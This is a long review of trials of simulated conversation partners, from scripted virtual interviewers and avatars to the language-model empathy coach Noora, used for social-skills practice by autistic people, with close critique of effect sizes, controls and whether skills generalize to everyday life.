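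Afterwards, the program scores a video of the user on seven qualities, including eye contact, facial expression and clarity. Rei then reads out positive and corrective comments. The program's scores had a correlation of at most 0.53 with psychiatrists' ratings of the same qualities in earlier recordings, so users will sometimes get feedback that an expert would disagree with.

The designers followed a rule from human-led training that the trainer must find something genuinely good in even the poorest performance. Every user therefore gets some praise. Unlike uniform affirmation, this feedback can show users what to keep and what to change, for example if Rei praises a user's clear speech and suggests turning towards the other person.

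The trial provides little evidence about autistic people, because Tanaka and colleagues recruited from the general public and excluded anyone with a history of treatment at a psychiatric hospital. Of 26 recruits, 18 finished, nine in each group. One group had four weekly training sessions of up to 30 minutes, and the other had none. Participants chose their group according to how often they could visit, so the trained group may have been keener from the start.

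Psychiatrists who did not know which participants had trained watched everyone in new role-plays and rated the trained group as having improved more in clarity (*r* = 0.30, where 0.5 is a large effect). The trained group also did better on one score for self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at something (*r* = 0.53), and on one for current anxiety (*r* = 0.49). These were three of more than twenty results, and some may be due to chance. Half of the difference in self-efficacy came from a fall in the untrained group's score.

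### Helping real customers through an avatar

A Japanese team instead had autistic people operate the animated character and talk with real partners. Kumazaki, Kamide and colleagues (2026), in *Social Role–Based Training Using a Computer Graphics Avatar*, placed an anime-style figure on a screen in a busy commercial facility. Autistic adults controlled it from a rehabilitation centre they knew well and used it to guide and help strangers. At first they made the avatar speak by pressing four buttons. Once they were used to this, they talked through a microphone while software altered their voices to suit the avatar.

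Here the script supported the learner, and the customers' reactions were unscripted. Participants could watch people's faces without being seen, and could stop relying on the buttons when they felt ready. Another participant sat beside them to observe and evaluate. A trainer behind them gave feedback and encouraged them to believe they could succeed, but could not control whether the customers approved.

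Kumazaki and colleagues enrolled 38 autistic adults and put 20 in the avatar group and 18 in the control group according to when they signed up. Both groups had five weekly one-hour lessons with a teacher, including role-plays. The avatar group also spent about another hour each week operating the avatar for half the time and observing for the other half. Any advantage for this group could therefore come from the extra time and attention, the avatar, or both.

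To test whether the training carried over to real conversations, the team sent participants to community cafés, where they spent about an hour trying to guide and help visitors. The participants and two research assistants rated qualities such as anxiety and self-efficacy on seven-point scales. Two weeks after training ended, the assistants' ratings of self-efficacy had risen from 3.90 to 5.15 in the avatar group and from 4.03 to 4.56 in the control group. Kumazaki and colleagues count this as a large effect (*d* = 0.75, on a scale similar to *g*). Participants' ratings of their own self-efficacy also favoured the avatar group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

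These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The team measured everyone twice before training began, two weeks apart, and the avatar group's score rose from 3.90 to 4.40 between the two measurements. Counting from just before training, the avatar group gained 0.75 points and the control group 0.31, so the difference between the groups is 0.44 points rather than 0.72.

The anxiety results have a similar problem. The avatar group's self-rated anxiety fell from 5.80 to 4.40, while the control group's went from 4.44 to 4.56. The two groups ended up almost equally anxious, and the avatar group's apparent advantage comes mainly from starting out much more anxious. People who score unusually high once tend to score closer to average later, even without treatment.

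The assistants did not know the purpose of the study, but they knew who was in which group. Each rating was a single, unvalidated question. The café visitors also knew beforehand that they would meet people from an autism program, which may have made them more patient than most strangers. Still, the study shows that autistic adults can practise with real, unscripted people at a comfortable distance, and all 38 completed it.

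In an earlier study from the same group, *Group-Based Online Job Interview Training Program Using Virtual Robot* (Kumazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2022), 15 autistic men took turns as interviewee, interviewer and evaluator, with virtual robots representing the interviewee and interviewer on screen. After 25 sessions of about 50 minutes, the men's ratings of how well they understood the interviewer's point of view had risen from 1.87 to 3.47 out of 5. Raters who did not know which recordings came first also scored the later interviews higher. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the test interview.

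### How much the results vary

These trials are a small selection, and such selections tend to favour successful trials. Karami and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2019 and combined 33 of virtual reality and augmented reality, which adds computer images to a view of the real world. Their abstract gives an overall effect of 0.74, which is close to large, but that figure comes from the 26 trials without a control group. The nine controlled trials gave 0.45 overall and only 0.20 for social and communication skills. The standard error of the latter figure was 0.23, so the controlled evidence for these skills is compatible with no effect.

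Uncontrolled trials usually show larger effects because any improvement during the training is counted as a result of it, including improvement from taking the same test twice. Karami and colleagues also had to calculate effects differently for the two kinds of trial. For uncontrolled trials, they divided the average change by how much the changes varied. For most controlled trials, they divided the difference between groups by how much people's scores varied. The 0.74 and the 0.45 are therefore not on quite the same scale.

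The nine controlled trials taught very different things, with very different results:

| What participants practised | Trained / untrained | Amount of practice | Overall effect (*g*) | Range across outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews with a virtual character (JobTIPS) | 11 / 11 | 1 session | 1.80 | 0.81 to 2.81 |
| Shopping | 33 / 23 | 5 sessions | 1.02 | One outcome |
| Social scenes projected around the user, short course | 36 / 36 | 1 hour | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
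| Job interviews (VR-JIT) | 16 / 10 | 10 hours | 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.73 |
| Job interviews (VR-JIT, later outcomes) | 15 / 8 | As above | 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.82 |
| Pronunciation | 11 / 11 | 3 sessions | 0.37 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Facing a specific fear | 16 / 16 | 4 sessions | 0.00 | −0.29 to 1.00 |
| Social scenes projected around the user, long course | 36 / 36 | 14 hours | −0.05 | −0.64 to 0.47 |
| Social skills with an augmented-reality app | 6 / 5 | 10 hours | −0.05 | −0.28 to 0.14 |

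Karami and colleagues appear to have counted one VR-JIT trial as two, which makes the evidence in this table look slightly broader than it is. The second VR-JIT entry lists 23 people, the same number who answered the six-month survey.

After 14 hours of practice in the long course of social scenes, participants did better than untrained people at expressing emotion (0.44) and at social give-and-take (0.47), which the course had taught directly. On a questionnaire about everyday skills, they did slightly better in communication (0.13) but worse in social behaviour (−0.23), self-direction (−0.48) and using community facilities (−0.64). There was no sign of a general improvement in daily life. The lower scores aren't enough to conclude that the course harmed participants, since these are a few outcomes among nine and the groups may have differed in other ways.

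The course on specific fears had a similarly narrow result. Ratings of the fear that participants had worked on improved a great deal (1.00), but their self-reported general anxiety did not (−0.04). If practice with a simulated partner works the same way, someone who rehearses a lunch invitation might become less afraid of giving that invitation but stay just as nervous about meetings.

Uncontrolled trials tend to overstate benefits, but some have still had disappointing results. In one, 19 children played with a virtual character several times a week for eight weeks. Afterwards they were hardly more likely to start an interaction with a partner (0.02) or to respond to one (0.07). In another, participants who played cooperative games in a virtual world got faster at completing puzzles (1.07) but exchanged fewer back-and-forth sentences (−0.65), so reporting only the puzzle results would have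 made the trial look successful.

### What the comparisons leave out

In most of the controlled trials, the comparison group got little or nothing in place of the simulator. Karami and colleagues say that the control participants in their nine trials received neither virtual nor conventional training. *Vocational Training in Virtual Environments for People With Neurodevelopmental Disorders* found eight studies, with ten assessments of real-world performance. Only two of the ten compared virtual training with another kind of training, and four had no control group. A simulator that works better than no training may still be no better than a workbook or an hour with a friend.

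These trials also can't show how much the critical feedback contributed. VR-JIT, which has the strongest record of any scripted partner for autistic people, marks down poor answers and has an interviewer, Molly, who can be unfriendly. But it also includes lessons, a score to beat and hours of repetition, and the control groups had none of these. To isolate the feedback, researchers would have to give one group the usual Molly and another a Molly who is always warm and praises every answer, then compare how the two groups do in interviews with people. None of these trials made that comparison. They show that most autistic trainees enjoy using a partner that sometimes withholds approval, but not that withholding approval made the training work.

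Many of the outcomes are also poorly suited to detecting the harm that critics of affirming chatbots fear. Several trials measured confidence or self-efficacy and treated any increase as a benefit. An increase usually does benefit people who underestimate themselves, but constant praise could raise confidence even in someone whose conversation skills had not improved. Trials in which outsiders rated a live conversation, such as those of VR-JIT, give better evidence of skill. None of the trials described here compared the reactions participants expected from other people with the reactions they got, so none can show whether practice made those expectations more accurate.

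The trials also covered a limited range of autistic people. Smith's first trial recruited young adults at what clinicians then called the high-functioning end of autism. Kumazaki and colleagues excluded people who had an intellectual disability or ADHD, took medication or could not communicate verbally. The school trials were less restrictive, but students still had to read at a third-grade level. The results are relevant to autistic people who could use a chatbot to rehearse, since they are roughly the group studied, but should not be extended to autistic people in general.

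*The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation* (Tan, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 studies of adults who were autistic or had schizophrenia, intellectual disability or ADHD. Most reported promising results, but several were small, and many of the studies without a control group had a serious or critical risk of bias.

### A larger trial in Denmark

A trial called STEPS should help address the small size of earlier trials. Andresen, Jeppesen and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *The Effect of Virtual Reality–Based Social Cognitive Training for Autistic Adults*. The trial is designed for 140 autistic adults in Denmark. Half receive 12 weekly one-hour training sessions in addition to their usual care, and the other half receive only usual care, which typically means a short course of information about autism and perhaps some counselling or practical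 help. By December 2025 the team had enrolled 97 people, and they expected results in December 2026.

In the sessions, participants meet virtual people in places such as a bus, a café or an office. A therapist runs the role-plays without a fixed script and adapts them to each person's goals. The therapist can also replay a conversation from the other person's point of view, so participants can see how they came across. Autistic adults helped develop the program, and Andresen and colleagues say it serves participants' own goals and does not enforce conformity to non-autistic standards. They will check part of this by measuring camouflaging before and after the program, and will also ask about unwanted effects.

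The main outcome is a 65-item questionnaire on social difficulties that participants fill in themselves. They will know whether they had the training, so hopes or gratitude could influence their answers. The trial also includes less subjective measures, including a social task scored by assessors who do not know who was trained and a questionnaire for someone who knows the participant. Improvement on all of these measures would be much more convincing than improvement on the main questionnaire alone.

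Even 140 people may be too few. Andresen and colleagues chose that number to give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5, which takes 63 people per group, and to allow for dropouts. If the true effect on social skills is closer to the 0.20 that Karami and colleagues found in controlled trials, the trial would need about 390 people per group to have the same chance of detecting it.

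## Trials of language-model coaches

A language model can give feedback on whatever the user says, so learners can practise finding their own words, whereas a scripted partner such as Molly can give feedback only on answers its designers wrote. Only a handful of studies have tested this with autistic people. The most informative concern Noora, the Stanford coach for verbal empathy, which here means replying in a way that fits what the other person is feeling.

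### An exercise with Noora

Noora begins with a leading statement that usually calls for sympathy or shared pleasure. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues give the example "My current job is too stressful" in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. The program displays the statement and reads it aloud. The user rates it as positive, neutral or negative, finds out whether the rating was right, and then types or speaks a reply.

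If the reply is "I'm sorry to hear that, is there anyone you could talk to?", Noora marks it correct, praises the concern it shows, and displays confetti. If the reply is "Well mine isn't", Noora marks it incorrect, explains that the user may seem not to care, and suggests expressing sympathy and asking whether the speaker is looking for another job.

The Stanford team prepared about 330 leading statements in advance, some drafted with a model's help, and several team members checked each one. They also wrote the sample answers that users see after a mistake. The language model, a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, only grades and comments on users' replies. The team gave it instructions and a few worked examples, mostly of difficult cases. Twenty autistic adolescents and adults tried the program before the trial, and their comments led the team to add the confetti and make the emotion in the statements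 clearer.

Noora's praise depends on how well the user replies, so users can learn from it, but its tone is consistently kind. Every correction begins with an encouraging phrase such as "almost there", and even the reply "Well mine isn't" received the comment "Warm, but not quite there."

Noora is also more restricted than an open-ended companion chatbot. Users cannot choose the topic, and each exercise ends after one reply, so they never practise continuing a conversation. Koegel and colleagues chose these limits partly because they feared that some autistic users might trust a chatbot too much or treat it as a friend.

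### How accurately Noora grades

To check Noora's feedback, two raters reviewed 300 of the nearly 4,000 replies that participants gave during the trial. They agreed with Noora's grade 85 percent of the time and found its comments relevant and reasonable 95 percent of the time. None of the comments was abusive or inappropriate.

In the disagreements that Koegel and colleagues describe, Noora was too strict. One participant answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The raters accepted this, but Noora rejected it for turning attention to the participant. Noora also sometimes rejected a sympathetic reply because of a grammatical mistake, whereas the team notes that human clinicians often reward the attempt.

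The raters' sample contained roughly equal numbers of replies that Noora had accepted and rejected. If every disagreement was a wrongful rejection, about 45 of the nearly 150 rejected replies, or three in ten, should have been accepted. This is an upper limit, because the paper does not report how many disagreements were wrongful rejections. Still, overly strict feedback could also mislead users about other people. Someone who learns from Noora that "me too" sounds selfish may come to think people take offence more easily than they do.

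### The randomized trial

Koegel and colleagues tested Noora between November 2023 and August 2024 with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35, 26 of them male. All had a formal diagnosis and could hold a conversation for 20 minutes, but gave an appropriate empathetic reply no more than 60 percent of the time in an initial test. Fifteen used Noora for about four weeks, and the other 15 were a waitlist control group.

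The team asked the Noora group to do at least 10 exercises a day, five days a week, for a total of 200. Twelve people completed between 259 and 389 exercises, while the other three completed 153, 146 and 55. They practised on their own and, once they had started, did not hear from the researchers until the final test. Scientific American reports that Koegel favours having an expert in the room to make sure an AI is building communication skills, but the trial tested Noora without one.

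Before and after the four weeks, each participant had a video call of about 20 minutes with a specialist in special education. During an otherwise ordinary chat, the specialist mentioned at least three unpleasant events, such as waking up with a bad headache, and two pleasant ones. A reply as short as "Bummer" counted as appropriate after "I had the worst day today", but "Uh huh" and "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" did not.

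| Appropriate empathetic replies | Noora group | Waitlist group |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 16.67% | 28.87% |
| After | 50.94% | 31.40% |
| Average gain that the paper reports | 37.67 points | 2.53 points |
| Gain calculated from the first two rows | 34.27 points | 2.53 points |

The Noora group's share of appropriate replies rose from about one in six to about one in two, while the waitlist group's barely changed. Stanford HAI reports an average increase of 38 percent, which is the paper's 37.67 rounded up and should be in percentage points. But the group's scores before and after differ by 34.27 points. Nobody dropped out, so the two figures should agree, and at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The discrepancy is small compared with the difference between the groups.

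Koegel and colleagues compared the gains with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks people by how much they improved and does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. The result (U = 35, p < 0.01) means that a randomly chosen Noora user had about an 84 percent chance of having improved more than a randomly chosen waitlisted person. The paper gives no confidence interval, but its averages and standard deviations imply that Noora users gained, on average, roughly 16 to 54 points more than the waitlist group. This is good evidence of some benefit, but the range is too wide to establish its size.

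### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

A malfunction weakened the randomization. The first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that did not call for empathy, so the team removed those ten people from the study and recruited ten replacements, matched with people in the control group. The replacements, who made up two-thirds of the Noora group, appear to have joined it without being randomized. If so, they may have differed from the earlier recruits in motivation or ability.

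The groups started about 12 points apart. Some of the Noora group's gain may therefore be a return toward the average, as with anxiety in the avatar trial, and that group also had more room to improve. Comparing only the final scores gives an advantage of about 20 points, with a confidence interval from about −4 to 44, which does not rule out chance. Adjusting for the starting scores would probably put the benefit between 20 and 35 points.

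The test also had only five cues, so one lucky or distracted reply could change a person's score by 20 points. However, deliberate or unconscious favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In 28 of the 30 final calls, the specialist did not know whether the participant had used Noora. A second scorer, who never knew which group participants were in, checked 20 recordings and agreed with 88 percent of the original scores.

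Individual results varied widely. Two participants went from 20 percent to 100 percent, while about a third of the group improved only a little. The team offered another four weeks to a few of the people who had improved little or not at all. All of them then improved, but without a comparison group it is unclear why. The trial did not retest anyone months later, so it can't show whether the gains lasted.

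### What users may have learned

Participants improved much less inside the program than in the video calls. Koegel and colleagues compared the first 50 replies of 14 users with their last 50, leaving out the person who had done only 55 exercises. Ten improved, by an average of 13.2 percentage points, one stayed the same, and three got slightly or moderately worse.

Many participants may have been able to give a sympathetic reply from the beginning. Across the trial, participants correctly identified the emotion in a statement 93 percent of the time. One participant, who scored 20 percent in the first call and 100 percent in the final call, had already passed 88 percent of the first 50 exercises. This person may have lacked the habit of offering sympathy without being prompted. In every exercise, Noora prompts the user to rate the emotion and then to reply.

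Four weeks of repetition could build that habit, which would be useful. Or participants may have recognized the test. After 200 or more exercises, someone who hears a researcher mention a headache on a video call may realize what kind of answer the researcher wants. The statements in the calls were new but similar to those in the exercises. An unscripted conversation with someone unconnected to the study would help separate these explanations.

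The participants' ratings of their own confidence are harder to interpret, and Koegel and colleagues call them mixed. The number who felt confident or very confident about asking questions to keep a conversation going rose from three to nine in the Noora group and from three to six in the waitlist group. For responding to other people's good or bad fortune, the skill Noora taught, the number rose from seven to nine in the Noora group and fell from six to four in the waitlist group. For starting a conversation, it rose from three to six in both groups, although only the Noora group had practised.

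Ten of the 15 participants enjoyed the program, the other five were neutral, and 14 would recommend it. Like VR-JIT's trainees, they accepted frequent correction, though the correction was gentle and they had volunteered to work on the skill.

### Three interns at a hospital

Koegel's team also tried Noora with three autistic hospital interns, aged 19 to 22, in a study Dolan describes. The interns used the program three days a week, before or after their shifts. During the working day, job coaches chatted with them in person or by phone, made occasional remarks about making a mistake or feeling overwhelmed, and recorded how the interns replied.

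The study used a multiple baseline design, in which researchers measure everyone repeatedly but start each person's training at a different time. Suppose three interns start in weeks two, four and six. If each improves only after starting Noora, a shared cause, such as getting used to the hospital, is much less likely than if all three improve in week two. Because each intern's earlier scores serve as the comparison, the design can provide evidence of cause and effect with very few people, but it can't show how many other autistic workers would benefit.

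The first intern gave empathetic replies about 50 percent of the time before training and 75 to 100 percent afterwards. The second started at about 29 percent and then scored consistently high. The third, whose replies had mostly been brief and literal, eventually reached 90 percent.

Dolan reports that all three interns improved as soon as they began using Noora, but also that the third improved significantly once he could dictate his answers. The study therefore changed two things for him, first adding training and then letting him practise aloud. Speaking may have suited him better or been closer to what he had to do at work. In the randomized trial, though, results did not depend noticeably on whether people typed or spoke.

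These conversations resemble everyday life more than a scheduled video call does, but the job coaches delivered planned cues. A coworker who is really upset may say less, or say it at a worse moment. The coaches also recorded the answers, so if they knew when each intern had started using Noora, their hopes for him could have influenced the scores.

### What the Noora studies did not compare or measure

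Like most trials of scripted partners, the randomized trial compared practice only with waiting. It did not compare it with a human trainer or with the same exercises without grading. An earlier face-to-face program from Koegel's group, on which Noora is based, also reported large improvements, but comparing results across separate studies is less reliable than testing both programs in one trial. Researchers have compared simulated practice with and without feedback among novice counsellors. That is closer to the comparison needed here, though the learners were not autistic people practising everyday conversation.

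The trial did not measure friendship, general wellbeing or masking. A person may say "I'm so sorry to hear that" more often and find conversations more tiring as a result, but the trial would record only the first change, as an improvement. Like the trials of scripted partners, it did not measure what participants expected from other people, and it had no group that practised with a partner that always affirmed them.

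The blog Autism Answers Back objects to the goal itself and calls Noora a "one-way adaptation program". Koegel and colleagues answer this kind of criticism by noting that Noora accepts many kinds of answer and that 51 of the 53 people they approached said they wanted to improve their socializing. That wish is a good reason to offer the program to those who want it, but it does not show that Noora's standard of empathy is right.

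The same team developed Noora and ran both studies. Koegel is also a partner in a private autism consultancy and edits the journal that published the randomized trial, though she took no part in editorial decisions about the paper. As with VR-JIT, an independent trial would be more persuasive.

A much larger Stanford study is enrolling participants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving Social Communication in Individuals With ASD Using AI* lists a target of 540 people, divided among nine modules of 30 adolescents and 30 adults each. In each module, 15 people from each age group will practise and 15 will wait, so the individual comparisons will be no larger than the one already completed.

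Some of the new modules teach skills with no obvious right answer, such as talking "the right amount", sharing the right amount of personal information and being tactful. Listeners disagree about these more than about whether to say something kind about a broken shoulder. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the conversation partner in the tests will know about the experiment. It would help if that person did not know which participants had trained.

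### A small-talk robot and a texting coach

Few other teams have tried language-model practice with autistic adults for longer than a single session. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, put a robot in people's homes for a week so they could practise casual conversation. Participants enjoyed it, and the researchers report notable progress in starting conversations and making eye contact, though a week is too short to show lasting change.

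In earlier work, people who chatted with an unmodified language model found it wordy and overly helpful, and one compared it to "speaking to a wall". The Yale team therefore gave the robot a second model, which checked whether each proposed reply was brief, coherent, suitable in tone and general enough for small talk. If a reply fell short, the second model sent the speaking model new instructions. A similar model could, in principle, check whether a practice partner was agreeing too readily, but this one did not.

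Ramnauth and colleagues also surveyed 50 autistic adults about the conversational skills they wanted to improve. Thirty-nine named keeping up a balanced exchange, 35 managing anxiety and 27 starting conversations. Noora's single-reply exercises address only a small part of these skills. The robot appeared to help people start conversations, which many respondents wanted, but eye contact was not among the five main themes in their answers. One respondent described a "debilitating consciousness" of eye contact and posture, which more training might ease or make worse.

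A trial that was recruiting in April 2026 will test a broader kind of support. According to Decentrialz's *Testing Conversational Agents as a Digital Companion*, the company Friendi.fi plans to enroll 38 autistic adults aged 18 to 35 in a randomized 10-week pilot of two conversational agents, a companion and a coach. The trial will partly use Goal Attainment Scaling, which measures progress toward goals chosen for each person, so participants can succeed without sounding less autistic.

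That trial will include only people who already work, volunteer or study, who manage their own finances, and who spend leisure time with peers, so its results may not apply to the most isolated people. Because the trial combines a companion with a coach, it will also be difficult to tell whether any benefit came from friendly company or from advice.

### Prototypes without evidence of lasting benefit

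SocialWise has a promising structure because it separates the conversation partner from the coach. One language-model agent plays the other person, and another reviews the conversation when the user asks for feedback, using documents about autism therapy. However, the design doesn't guarantee that the partner will ever be difficult.

Tang asked 34 autistic adults to rate SocialWise after at least one role-play. They rated its helpfulness 4.15 out of 5, and all said they would recommend it. Half named reduced anxiety in real conversations as a benefit, but someone who had done only one role-play could hardly have known that yet. Tang says the study was not a clinical trial, and no one has yet tested whether users converse differently after using SocialWise.

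*Large language models for autism* (Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game for practising social understanding, and the same caution applies to it. Scientific American reports that the Israeli start-up Arrows launched Skill Coach, an AI avatar for practising basic conversation, despite the shortage of data. Koegel told Dolan that most apps of this kind lack scientific validation, and that some may help while others do harm.

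### What the 2026 reviews found

Recent systematic reviews confirm that there is little research. Kuca, Stencel and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder*, searched five databases for studies published from 2016 to December 2025. To qualify, a study needed at least six participants in the intervention group, a confirmed diagnosis of autism and more than one session. Only 14 studies qualified, and they mostly involved children. Half had 13 or fewer participants.

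Only one of the 14 studies used a large language model as its main tool, and it did not involve conversation practice. Parents in that study carried out exercise programs that ChatGPT had recommended for their autistic children. Kuca and colleagues also count several systems that followed fixed rules, including VR-JIT, as AI. A favourable conclusion about "AI interventions" in this review is therefore mostly about robots, virtual reality and other adaptive software.

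Kuca and colleagues report no adult participants in the 14 studies they reviewed. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the Noora trial, published in 2025, included adults but is not among the 14. It may be missing because Kuca and colleagues required standardized assessments, whereas Koegel's team scored conversations with its own test. Even with Noora added, there would be very few relevant trials. Kuca and colleagues also found very little data on whether skills carry over to everyday settings over months or years.

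Another review seems more encouraging. In *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis (2026) found 24 randomized trials and concluded that generative AI was effective for language and communication skills. But they combined studies of autism with studies of ADHD, dyslexia, dyscalculia and cognitive impairment, and they warn that AI may not work equally well for each group. Evidence that a program helps people with dyslexia to write, for example, is of little use in deciding how an autistic adult should practise inviting a coworker to lunch.

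## Whether practised skills carry over to everyday conversation

In Noora's randomized trial, people who had practised offered more sympathy to a specialist on a video call. Nobody checked whether this skill generalized to everyday conversation, such as with a sister who has a headache or a coworker who has just missed her bus.

A single test after training cannot show that a skill has generalized. Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond intervention into daily life*, argue that a trial needs at least two measurements of the same skill. The first should match the training as closely as possible, with the same person, place and materials, to show that the learner acquired the skill. The second should change at least one of these. Scorers should not know who had the training.

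With both measurements, researchers can tell four outcomes apart. Suppose the woman who wants to ask a coworker to lunch practises with a chatbot, and researchers judge her invitations there and then at work:

- If she improves in both places, the result fits what the training was meant to do.
- If she improves only with the chatbot, she has learned the skill and failed to generalize it.
- If she improves in neither place, she has learned nothing that could carry over. A trial that tested her only at work would mistake this for a failure to generalize.
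- If she improves only at work, she learned some other way. Perhaps the practice gave her the nerve to try, and her coworkers' reactions taught her the rest.

Noora's results lean towards the last of these, since participants gained far more in the video calls than in the exercises.

### A ladder of outcomes

Trials measure outcomes at very different distances from the training. The table arranges them as a ladder, starting with the closest.

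| Outcome | What a good result leaves open | Trials of simulated partners |
|---|---|---|
| Score inside the program | Whether the learner can do the same with a person | VR-JIT, Noora |
| Staged conversation with a researcher or actor | Whether the learner does it when nobody has arranged the occasion | VR-JIT and its youth version, Noora, the virtual trainer Rei |
| Ratings by people who know the participant | Whether they saw a change or only expected one | Planned in the Danish trial STEPS |
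| Unprompted behaviour in daily life | Whether it makes the person's life better | Closest so far: the avatar trial's café visits and Noora's hospital study |
| Jobs, friendships and wellbeing | Whether the training was the cause | VR-JIT and its youth version, for work only |

Most of the evidence for simulated partners comes from staged conversations, so how researchers stage them matters. Idris, van Pelt and colleagues (2022), in *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version*, used a common test in which an autistic teenager talks for three minutes with a stranger of about the same age and the opposite sex. Researchers instruct the stranger to be warm, friendly and interested, to smile, and to support the conversation while leaving the teenager room to lead. These instructions make the test fair by giving everyone roughly the same partner, but they also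 make that partner behave rather like an affirming chatbot. A learner who had come to believe that everybody is delighted to talk would not score lower for it, so the test could miss the harm that critics of such chatbots worry about.

Another approach is to count what people do. In *The development of the conversation skills assessment tool*, Politis, Clemente and colleagues (2023) recorded three autistic young adults talking with a researcher in person and in a virtual world, and built a seven-item scale for scoring the recordings. The same scale works in both settings, so it suits a test of generalization, which needs a measurement in each. But raters have to decide whether a question or an answer was "appropriate", and a count doesn't measure whether either person enjoyed the conversation.

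### Why effects shrink

Carruthers and colleagues note that trials with young autistic children often find clear effects on the trained skill and much weaker ones on everyday functioning. Part of the reason is that improving a skill has a smaller effect on outcomes that depend only partly on that skill. In the trial of VR-JIT's youth version, mock-interview scores had a correlation of 0.31 with later employment. If training raised interview scores by half a standard deviation, and if the whole correlation existed because better interviews lead to jobs, which is a generous assumption, the expected effect on employment would be only about 0.5 × 0.31, or 0.16 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. A small trial that finds no effect on jobs or friendships is therefore weak evidence about whether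 the training worked. If a small trial finds a very large effect, chance is a likely explanation.

According to most theories of learning, a skill carries over more readily the more features the new situation shares with the old one. Designers may misjudge which features count because, as Carruthers and colleagues point out, autistic learners may not see the same common elements as non-autistic people do. For example, a designer might think a simulated lunch invitation needs only a request and a reply, but for the learner, the essential features of a real one may be the noise, the eye contact and the coworker's half-finished sentence.

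How a conversation goes also depends on the other person. A coworker can decline or misread a good invitation. Some learners also have few chances to use what they have practised, especially if they are neither working nor studying.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Results depend on who is asked, and the clearest evidence for this comes from children and teenagers in group training with human leaders. *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder* (Gates, Kang and Lerner, 2017) combined 19 randomized trials and found an overall effect size of 0.51, but the effect varied widely depending on who reported the results.

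| Source of the rating | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Young people themselves | 0.92 |
| Tests and tasks | 0.58 |
| Parents | 0.47 |
| Observers | 0.40 |
| Teachers | Not significant (*p* = 0.11) |
| Young people, on what they knew | 1.15 |
| Young people, on what they did | 0.28 (*p* = 0.31) |

The young people reported that they had learned a great deal about social behaviour, but not that they behaved very differently. With knowledge excluded, the estimated effect on self-reports was 0.28, which was not statistically significant. That estimate is compatible with no effect but also with a useful one, so Gates and colleagues go a little too far when they say that self-reports show no change. Even so, the gap between 0.28 and the estimate of 1.15 for knowledge is hard to explain away.

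Someone can score much higher on a knowledge test after training by remembering the lessons, without having used the skills. PEERS, a widely studied program from the University of California, Los Angeles, teaches friendship skills through weekly lessons, role-play and homework, usually with a parent as coach. Its test for young adults has 30 questions with two possible answers each. One question is whether to tell a new date about your dating history or avoid the subject, and the program's answer is to avoid it. In *Fostering Friendship and Dating Skills Among Adults on the Autism Spectrum* (Płatos, Wojaczek and Laugeson, 2023), 15 autistic adults took a Polish version before training. Their average score was about what guessing would produce, so they could improve a lot by learning the program's answers, even if they never went on a date.

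PEERS shows the same pattern across trials. Zheng and colleagues (2021) pooled nine studies of adolescents and found the largest effect on social knowledge and the smallest on how often participants got together with friends. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies and also found that knowledge improved. *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials* lists one PEERS trial with a large effect (1.04) on the number of get-togethers that teenagers hosted. But PEERS assigns socializing with peers as homework, so this number partly measures whether participants did the homework. Invitations from other people would be better evidence, because they depend on someone else wanting to meet again. Płatos and colleagues used a questionnaire that covers both hosted and invited get-togethers, but they added the two together to limit the number of outcomes.

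Wolstencroft, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Group Social Skills Interventions, and Meta-analysis of Outcomes*, reviewed trials with people aged 6 to 25 and found large effects on a questionnaire that parents fill in. Parents may notice changes at home that nobody else can see, but they usually know their child has had training and hope it worked.

The trial by Idris and colleagues shows how much results can depend on who does the rating. They randomly assigned 106 Dutch adolescents to PEERS or to a program of the same length about topics such as self-acceptance, planning and difficult emotions. Both groups improved about equally in the staged conversation. Teachers, who did not know which program a student was in, also saw similar improvement in both groups. Only the adolescents and their parents reported greater gains from PEERS. Parents in the PEERS group had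 attended 14 coaching sessions, while the other parents had received summaries by email. Perhaps the coaching changed life at home, where teachers could not see it, or perhaps it changed how the parents rated their children. If the comparison group had been on a waiting list instead, the improvement in the staged conversation would probably have been credited to PEERS.

A newer and larger review, *A Systematic Review of Implicit Versus Explicit Social Skills Group Programs*, is more discouraging. Afsharnejad, Whitehorne-Smith and colleagues (2024) pooled 49 randomized trials with autistic people aged 6 to 18 and found signs of publication bias, where trials with good results are more likely to be published. After they corrected for it, no overall effect remained, although self-reports, parent reports and researcher reports each still showed a small effect. Such corrections are rough because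 they estimate unpublished results, but they are a reason to treat the 2017 figure of 0.51 as optimistic.

### Young children across home, school and laboratory

Research on young children gives more direct evidence about generalization, although it concerns much simpler skills. The 2020 review by Carruthers and colleagues covered children under six who were learning to play, start communicating and share attention with another person. Of 38 randomized trials that might have qualified, only 12 measured both learning and generalization. In nine of these, with 747 children in total, the children learned the skill they were taught. Eight of the nine found that at least some of this learning carried over to a new person, place or activity.

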